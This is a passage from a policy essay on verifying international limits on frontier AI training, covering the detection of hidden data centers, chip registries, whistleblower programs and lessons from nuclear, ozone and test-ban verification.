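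Even a 33% chance of detection might be enough to deter a violator facing a heavy penalty, since the threshold in the earlier example was 25%. It is well below the 77% needed to deter a state that expects lasting dominance from AI.

Split training is inefficient, which also helps the overseer because a violator needs more sites. To finish as quickly as one site with 100,000 chips, a violator would need about 40 sites of 5,000 chips each, rather than 20, if the efficiency loss grows as Epoch AI's rough extrapolation suggests. If the overseer has a 2% chance of finding each site, its chance of finding at least one rises from 33% with 20 sites to 55% with 40.

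These figures assume that the chances of finding each site are independent, which is unlikely. A government would probably use the same design and precautions at every site, so a detection method that failed at one would tend to fail at the others. In the extreme case, the overseer has a 10% chance of finding all 20 sites and otherwise finds none. The chance of finding at least one is then 10% rather than 88%, even though each site still has a 10% chance of discovery. But links between sites could also help investigators, because an invoice from a shared supplier could lead them from the first site to the rest.

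Finding one site does not stop the run, because the other 19 still have 95% of the chips and the newer training methods can continue when a group of chips drops out. Under the MIRI draft, finding an undeclared site with 5,000 H100s is enough to prove a violation. If the agreement only licensed training runs, the overseer would also have to show that the site's chips were contributing to a larger run.

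### People, suppliers and repairs

A violator with 20 sites has to hide not only the buildings but also 20 sets of electrical and cooling equipment and the people who install them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining suppliers' records with news reports, social media posts and infrared images to choose sites for inspection. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, partly because these methods can reveal many kinds of violation and governments have used them before.

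Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 5,000 chips would have two or three faults a day. Software can work around many of them, but over a run of several weeks each site would still need deliveries of parts and technicians to replace them and reconnect cables. Using the earlier leak calculation, 20 sites with 50 staff each would have a 63% chance of at least one leak if the risk per person were 1 in 1,000, and about a 10% chance if it were 1 in 10,000.

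A secret data center may be easiest to detect while it is being built. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that even an underwater data center would be easier to detect during construction than in operation. An overseer loses much of this advantage if the violator moves chips into existing buildings.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that distributed training is feasible but costs more, that it is more likely to be exposed the longer it runs, and that whistleblower programs and chip registries would make it much harder to hide.

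Governments have had mixed success hiding nuclear facilities. Before 1991, Iraq ran a large secret program to enrich uranium while international inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and outsiders learned its full scale only after the Gulf War. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, but American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, about two years before the plant began enriching uranium. Overseers of AI training might not get that much warning, because a government that already had the chips and buildings could finish a training run in a couple of months.

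## The view that visibility can be built by agreement

A government can hide a building with 5,000 AI chips partly because nobody has required it to say how many chips it owns. Some advocates of licensing think states could change this by agreeing to declare their chips, admit inspectors and let others track new chips from the factory. On this view, governments could license training before it is easy to see, because the agreement itself would produce the evidence. Nuclear safeguards are the main precedent.

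### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these countries must accept safeguards on all such material, which means declaring it and the plants that hold it. The plants keep accounts, and inspectors measure the stock and compare:

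unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should then hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

These figures exist because governments agreed to produce them, and a satellite could not supply them. They are less useful at very large plants, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

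### What the accounts missed in Iraq

These accounts cover only what a state declares, so Iraq's secret enrichment program did not appear in them. Whenever inspectors checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, all of it was there. Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there and at other sites, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of this too. According to a survey that the US Air Force commissioned after the 1991 Gulf War, American planners began the air campaign with two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later identified more than 20. They could do this because the UN Security Council had ordered Iraq, after its defeat, to give them access to any site. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning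 shots. Iraq admitted to the program the following month.

Many governments later gave inspectors wider access voluntarily. This is a closer precedent for an AI agreement, which would not begin with a defeated country that cannot refuse inspectors. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997, states also declare their uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice or less and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal past enrichment. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

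The protocol has exposed activities that the earlier rules missed. In 2004, a few months after it took effect in South Korea, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. The amount was far too small for a weapon, and no satellite could have detected the work.

Inspectors can also catch a false declaration without being able to find out what the state actually did. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once. Chemical analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times, but North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. A state can also withdraw consent it has already given, as Iran did in 2021 when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Outsiders then lose much of what the agreement let them see, although the refusal is itself a warning.

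### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Production for almost all uses was due to end worldwide by 2010, and governments reported that it had. Old foam still leaks the gas, but those emissions should have been falling slowly.

Scientists can check this because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and breaks down at a known rate of about 2% a year, or roughly 100,000 tonnes. If emissions are about 54,000 tonnes a year, the total in the air should fall by about 46,000 tonnes. In May 2018, researchers led by NOAA reported that the decline had slowed markedly after 2012. They allowed for changes in air circulation and estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, probably because someone was making the gas again.

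That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had confirmed using CFC-11 in foam. A study published in May 2019 located much of the source using air measurements. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded peaks in CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China, and researchers used weather models to trace where the air had come from. They estimated that the region had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

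China inspected foam factories, seized illegal CFC-11 and prosecuted some of those involved. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, close to their level before the increase, and global emissions were down to about 52,000 tonnes. Factories had hidden their production from officials, but it stopped or nearly stopped soon after scientists exposed it.

This only partly supports the idea that agreements create visibility. Scientists had been measuring CFC-11 since the 1970s, before the treaty existed, and they don't need China's permission to sample air in South Korea. The treaty added reported production figures to compare the measurements with. Because governments had reported almost no production, an increase of 13,000 tonnes pointed to a violation, whereas in 1980 it would only have shown that the foam industry was growing.

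AI training releases no such gas, so an AI agreement would have to create both the declared figure and a way of checking it. It would also have to work faster, because a frontier training run can finish in a few months, while scientists took more than five years to report the rise in CFC-11 emissions.

### Declaring the chips that already exist

Inspectors under an AI agreement would count chips, much as nuclear inspectors count plutonium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND and colleagues, examines rules for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. To catch misuse of declared chips, an overseer needs ways to check what they are doing, such as power meters and network monitors. To find undeclared chips, it needs tracking, inspections and information from insiders. A violator will choose whichever route is less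 likely to be detected, so the system is only about as effective as the weaker of these two sets of methods.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but probably could after five years of serious work. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can split training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere have also begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches but says that practical arrangements still need research and testing.

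The first step is for owners to declare their chips. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, chips controlled by one organization count as a single cluster even if they are in different places, so a state could not escape the duty to declare 100,000 chips by spreading them across 20 buildings. It could still leave them out of its declaration, but the omission would itself be a violation.

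The declarations would feed a registry listing each chip's identity and owner. Some chips already contain a secret digital key that can identify them. Harack and colleagues also mention a much simpler method, sticking glitter on the hardware and photographing it. The pattern is random and hard to copy, so an inspector can compare it with the photograph to see whether someone has swapped the part.

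Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has declared 100,000 chips but secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose chips from the register at random and ask to see them, each request has a 5% chance of hitting a missing one. With 60 requests, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 500 chips are missing, inspectors need about 600 requests for the same result. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to catch an owner who moves declared chips. It doesn't work against an owner who never declared them, because inspectors can only ask for chips on the list, which is the same gap that Iraq exploited.

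### Following new chips out of the factory

Tracking at the factory helps close this gap for new chips, because inspectors can register them before the buyer can hide them. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting chip factories to count what they produce. The count has to match the number of chips that owners declare, just as an exporter's morphine figures have to match the importer's.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction and checking the location and owner of a random sample. Video cameras could support these checks, and small users might be exempt. The exemption would have to be narrow, since a violator could otherwise buy chips through hundreds of small companies and combine the chips later.

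Some checks could be done remotely. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes one in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A fast reply to a server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause a delay. The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler is most likely to divert them. IAPS suggests using the method as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

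### What inspectors and insiders add

Site inspections show whether the chips in a building match the register. Harack and colleagues think states should accept AI inspections more easily than many arms inspections, because an inspector walking through a data center mainly sees the layout, the equipment and the cables. Their main concern is scale, since inspectors could not repeatedly examine millions of chips in detail. They could instead check each site once, return when the owner changes something, and make random or short-notice visits.

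Inspectors could also borrow an IAEA method that addresses part of the problem in Iraq. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data center's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. These checks would not reveal undeclared buildings, which inspectors can find only if they know where to look.

Whistleblowers could tell the overseer where to look. In one version of the scheme, employees could confidentially read parts of their employer's declaration. A technician who maintains 5,000 chips in a converted warehouse would then notice if the declaration left the warehouse out. Employees would also meet the overseer's staff regularly in person, so that contacting them would not look suspicious. They could receive a reward for reporting a violation.

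These measures work by making each person more likely to report a secret run. OpenAI credited 287 of its people as contributors to GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a secret run, the chance of at least one report would be 25%. If protection and rewards raised each person's chance to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. But a secret project would probably use fewer people and choose them more carefully, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed.

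The two groups disagree about how much to rely on insiders. Baker and colleagues think a whistleblower program could cover every kind of violation and count it as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, although they are unsure how reliable it would be. When the stakes are high, Harack and colleagues would use insiders only to support other methods, because a government could hire loyal staff and keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation. They are probably right about a secret military project, but whistleblowing is more promising at a company, where employees change jobs and often disagree with their managers.

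National intelligence would still matter. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments' intelligence agencies. An agency may be reluctant to publish what it knows because that could expose its source. Under an agreement, it can privately give inspectors an address, and the inspectors can find evidence there that everyone can see.

### Making the licence worth having

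All of this assumes that states want to join. Several proposals would give them a reason by making access to AI chips depend on joining. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A certified country would regulate its own AI developers to an agreed minimum standard. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries and ban imports of products made with those countries' AI.

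*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the chip rule. National regulators might have to approve frontier training runs in advance, and an international agency would check the regulators' work. Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make these chips. International export rules cover many nuclear goods that have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

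The Montreal Protocol used a similar incentive. It restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers.

The deterrence formula shows why this could help. The earlier version assumed that a violator gets nothing extra from obeying the rule. Suppose instead that certification brings a benefit B, such as access to chips, and that a violator loses it when caught. Cheating then stops paying when

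p > G ÷ (G + L + B)

With a gain of 10 and a weak penalty of 2, an overseer previously had to catch 83% of violators. If a violator also loses access to chips, and that access is worth 28, the overseer has to catch only 10/40, or 25%. The penalty also becomes easier to impose, because suppliers only have to stop selling.

A government also has to trust that the other members will enforce the rule. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept selling chips to uncertified buyers could lose its own access. This threat does little to restrain the countries that control the supply. The United States designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and would be hard to punish by withholding them. A country that has stockpiled chips or can make its own also has less to lose.

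### Chips that the registry would miss

Even a registry that covered 99% of all chips could miss enough for two secret runs on 100,000 chips each. The table compares two specific gaps with a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Chips an overseer could miss | H100-equivalents | Number of such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 3 to 16 |
| Made by Huawei in 2026 | 155,000 to 400,000 | 1 to 4 |

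The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but indictments and news investigations contain evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or reached China anyway. Including undetected cases, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing capacity. Such estimates are very uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

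Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair as a share of world sales, since the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. But they would matter to a licensing body because they would be enough for six large clusters.

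Trade figures provide separate evidence. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The INCB looks for this kind of mismatch in the drug trade. The server mismatch was found too late to stop the shipments, because nobody had to match the two countries' paperwork before the servers left.

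Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how hard it can be to find chips after a sale. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000, more than a third of that total. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip was where it should have been, Nvidia could not find them all at first.

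An official might catch some diversion just by asking a buyer, before the sale, where it plans to power its servers. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. The servers would have needed more than 100 MW, while all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred.

These cases occurred without an international chip registry, so they do not show that one would fail. The United States was trying to enforce its own rule against buyers whose government had not agreed to it. An agreement that included China could require Chinese officials to report the same chips on arrival. But the smuggling is direct evidence against relying on conditional sales alone, because an uncertified country would have the same reasons to smuggle.

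Such a country might not need to smuggle chips. Megaspeed's Chinese customers could use chips in Southeast Asia over the internet, which is generally legal. About 9 million of the H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. A rule on chip sales would therefore have to cover remote customers as well as the chips' location.

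### Old chips and Chinese chips

Chips already sold are harder to count than new ones, because no inspector recorded them as they left the factory. The overseer would have to reconstruct the total from sales records, and even careful analysts make mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, which had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. A state that left 100,000 chips out of its first declaration would be hiding a tenth of that amount.

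Old chips will make up a shrinking share of the total. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. At about 2.5 H100s each, that is roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as companies sold in the previous four years. If a registry had begun tracking new chips in January 2026, it would cover nearly half of the total by the end of the year. Each year of delay adds millions of chips that an overseer will have to trace later.

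Chips made outside the monitored supply chain are a smaller gap for now. By the same estimate, Huawei will make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 1 to 2% of American output. Even the low end would be enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Monitoring TSMC in Taiwan would not reveal chips made in Chinese factories, so a complete count needs China's cooperation. Another gap, according to Harack and colleagues, is that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as AI chips. An agreement would have to track these too or limit what they can do.

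A registry could therefore make secret frontier training much harder without ruling it out. It would be most reliable for chips that its members make after it begins. For older chips, the overseer would still depend on honest declarations, informants and intelligence, much as the IAEA did when it looked for undeclared uranium.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access without waiting for an international agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish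 independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor who works inside a company for months can learn things that a satellite can't show, such as which models the company is training and whether its staff follow its safety rules. A company would also find it harder to hide a large training run from someone who talks to its engineers every week. These arrangements could give future inspectors experience in protecting trade secrets while reporting problems.

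But assessors can check only the companies that invite them, and a company planning to break the rules can refuse to invite them or limit what they see. They have no right to enter another developer's data center or a government's secret project. Even at a company that cooperates, they may not know about a site that managers have kept secret from most of the staff. To look for one, they would need the company's chip purchase records and rental contracts as well as access to its models. If the records listed 150,000 chips and the known sites held only 100,000, the assessors would have a reason to ask where the rest were.

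## The view that politics decides more than visibility

An assessor who reads a company's chip purchases and rental contracts may find a hidden data center. The same records show how quickly the company can expand, which suppliers it depends on and whether it works for the military. A company can protect itself with a confidentiality agreement, but a government that admits inspectors from a rival state has no court to turn to if they pass on what they learn.

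Some scholars of arms control therefore expect the main limits on an AI licence to be political. Governments must decide how much to reveal and how much doubt about the other side to accept. Better satellites and chip registries change what is at stake in those decisions, but governments still have to make them.

### Proof that also exposes weaknesses

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less, even though they could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply if they all did so. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare, since a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

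The trouble is that inspectors learn other things on the way. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm secretly while another watches it, and an agreement has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency:** the watched state must be open enough for the risk of detection to deter it from cheating.
- **Security:** it must not be so open that the other state would gain by using what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces.

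An agreement is possible only if

openness needed to deter cheating ≤ greatest openness that is still safe

Suppose inspectors need access to 20 sites to deter cheating, but could plan an effective attack if they saw more than 12. Then no number of sites satisfies both governments. If better satellites reduce the number needed to 10, access to 10, 11 or 12 sites would satisfy both. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

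Iraq in the 1990s is the most damaging example. One agency, the Special Security Office, concealed Iraq's weapons programs and protected its president, Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. So even after Iraq had suspended its weapons programs, by 1996, it had a reason to obstruct inspectors. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

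Britain had a similar worry in the early 1930s, when governments discussed limits on armies and air forces. Its navy warned that inspectors would discover how far stocks of war material had fallen. A minister called this "the bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that the French would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend France.

Careful design can ease the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors enforcing a ban on intermediate-range missiles be allowed to go anywhere at any time. American officials later realized they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors instead watched the exit of one Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* reports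 that they stayed for two decades and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

### Two properties that decide how hard the problem is

In a 2023 study, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked which technologies make this trade-off severe. They rated each technology on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its regulated use (military, in their cases) from its permitted uses. If distinguishability is low, the observer needs more access. Integration is how widely the economy and the military use the technology. If integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others.

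They applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some are counted more than once because they changed over time, which brings the total to 29 cases.

| Combination | Cases | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | US and Soviet limits, at first without inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, without inspections |
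| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Satellites and spacecraft since 1970 | Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

The naval treaties limited the size and total tonnage of large warships. Governments checked one another through spies and newspapers, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and its guns and armour set it apart from a merchant ship. A spy could miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the British navy considered such small breaches unimportant.

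Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to define. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When the two superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help but would reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. Three rounds of talks had failed by 1989. Hostility between the superpowers does not fully explain the failure, since they agreed on intrusive missile inspections during the same period.

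A technology can also move from one row of the table to another. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans demanded inspections and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and looked different from space rockets. The Americans dropped their demand, and the two countries agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. On either account, agreement came after the missiles had become easier to monitor, which counts against the view that politics alone decides.

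The study is a limited guide to AI. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the technology ratings themselves, and only two cases support the most hopeful row. They also left out components such as microprocessors because a component is not a weapon in itself, so none of their cases tests a limit on computing power.

### Where AI training belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail for the same reasons that agreements on anti-satellite weapons do. An AI system's purpose is hidden in its software, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. A data center may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and weapons designers in the same week, and an inspector who checks its training runs could learn about the work of all three.

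But a licence for frontier training can apply to every run above a compute threshold, whether military or civilian. On this argument, AI training is more like building warships, because the largest sites are conspicuous and governments could rely mostly on satellites and limited inspections. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a battleship was itself the regulated object, while a data center is only a place where a regulated run might happen.

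Others could compare AI with nuclear technology. AI has many uses, but frontier training is specialized and few organizations can afford it. A government could require those organizations to train in separate buildings with no other customers, so that inspectors would see little besides training. Companies would no longer be free to move chips between training and serving users, and the buildings would still contain their most valuable trade secrets.

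In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), an OpenAI employee, rates the stages of AI development separately by how easily military use can be distinguished from civilian use. Hickey rates this distinguishability as low to medium for computing power, low for data and very low for algorithms. These ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, make computing power the most promising of the three to monitor, though it is much harder to classify than a battleship.

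Frontier training in shared data centers therefore seems closest to the anti-satellite case, because inspectors would need a lot of access and could learn a great deal from it. Training in separate buildings would be closer to the nuclear case. The cryptographic methods that Lawfare describes, in which a state runs agreed software on its private data and the other side can verify the result without seeing the data, might have the same effect.

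For technologies in the worst row, Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with them rather than whether they have them. Governments would then respond to an AI-assisted attack, for example, but not to a training run. This avoids most inspections, but the response comes after the damage, so it cannot replace a licence meant to stop a dangerous model from being built.

### Three inspections or seven

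The talks before the 1963 test ban treaty show how governments argue over uncertain evidence. Seismometers could pick up underground nuclear tests but could not always tell them from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to identify 90% of underground events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to check the rest, which Soviet experts put at 20 a year and American experts at 100, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test.

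The United States at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified events there. It later considered eight to ten sufficient, and in February 1963 it asked for seven, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports from declassified documents that President Kennedy was willing to accept six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

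The Soviet and American governments even disagreed about how many inspections the United States had offered to accept. Soviet officials believed that the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four, but Dean insisted that the figure was eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Twenty events were a fifth of the unidentified events in a year, so there were about 100 a year. Suppose some of these were secret tests and inspectors chose which events to visit at random.

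| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors would have done better than this if they had visited the most suspicious events first. Seven inspections could still easily have missed a single test, though three might have deterred a long series. In the earlier example with a heavy penalty, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 25%, which three inspections just reach for ten tests. For a violator that expects a much larger gain, the required chance was 77%, and seven inspections fall well short of it. Seismologists could estimate the chances of detection, but they could not determine how much a secret test series was worth to Moscow or how much risk Washington should accept.

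Both governments also had motives unrelated to earthquakes. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position", which is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons, so better detection would not have removed their objection. But the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with one.

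On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators turned to the limited ban, which needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests. They finished it in ten days, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in Geneva. Governments still did not agree on a complete ban, and in the three decades after the failed talks they carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Their failure to agree even after monitoring improved is strong evidence that poor visibility was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one.

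### Twenty years of joint testing

Scientists used part of that time to prepare a monitoring system. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. Its task was to work out how seismic stations around the world could share measurements and identify suspicious events.

*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes three worldwide trials. In 1984, stations exchanged mainly short summaries of recorded signals, such as their arrival times and strengths. In 1991, they also exchanged the full recordings, which were much larger. From January 1995, they sent data to a prototype of the international center that a treaty would need. The participants practised mostly on earthquakes, so no government had to reveal a weapons test to take part.

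Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It relies on four monitoring technologies. Seismic monitoring was the most developed of these at the time, largely because of this group of experts, according to the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR (1996). The experts had a tested system ready when governments finally wanted it, but they could not make governments join the treaty. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

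### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article published that August by a Canadian professor, applies these lessons to AI. Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a compute threshold and let the other side monitor it. The argument is that the familiar problems feed one another:

1. A government worries about what its rival could work out from monitoring data, so it provides less.
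2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country point to this uncertainty and demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the original worry worse.

AI can speed up this cycle. Better software finds more violations in the same data, but it also extracts more secrets. Even daily totals of chip use, combined with power consumption, job advertisements and satellite images, could reveal when a laboratory starts training a new model or how often a country's chips fail. Before handing over data, a government must also consider what its rival's future software will find in it.

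In the earlier example, inspectors needed 20 sites, but the safe limit was 12. Suppose better software cuts the number they need to 10 but also lowers the safe limit to eight. Detection has improved, but the two governments still have no agreement that both can accept.

Daley also expects political opponents to exploit real technical doubts, as they did in the test ban talks. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, but this requires suitable rock and a lot of digging that others might notice. Opponents of the ban assumed that muffling would be easy and called the whole ban unverifiable. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same claim by pointing to ever smaller hidden runs, or to training methods that need less computation.

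Daley's main proposed remedy is "filterability", which means separating proof of compliance from everything else that monitoring might reveal. The inspected state should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A device that reports once a day whether a site has stayed within its limit sends 365 yes-or-no answers a year, or 365 bits. A power meter that records one of 1,000 levels every second sends about 10 bits each time, or 315 million bits a year. A rival can infer far less from the first record than from the second, although even a single "no" might show when a large run began.

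The sensor outside the Soviet missile factory worked on the same principle. It also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Daley's argument, because it was a better instrument that made agreement easier. Daley gives no example of the full cycle, so the argument shows only that the cycle could happen, not that it usually does.

Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited monitoring tasks, which is far from a treaty between great powers. Intelligence agencies would also still combine the reports with information from elsewhere. Daley therefore also proposes that experts test possible ways of cheating in advance, under conditions agreed by both governments. An opponent who raised a new objection would then have to compare it with published error ranges. This work would have to go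 much faster than the 20 years the seismologists took, because AI changes quickly.

### How much doubt is tolerable

A month later, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon reached a similar view of the history in their co-written newsletter, *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026). They argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, though the available technology also mattered. They advise people who design AI verification not to plan around the worst case, and to prepare the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely.

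They also point out that writers on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian program remains civilian, and the parties to an arms treaty check one another. An AI licence could involve both, since an agency might inspect companies while the United States and China watched each other.

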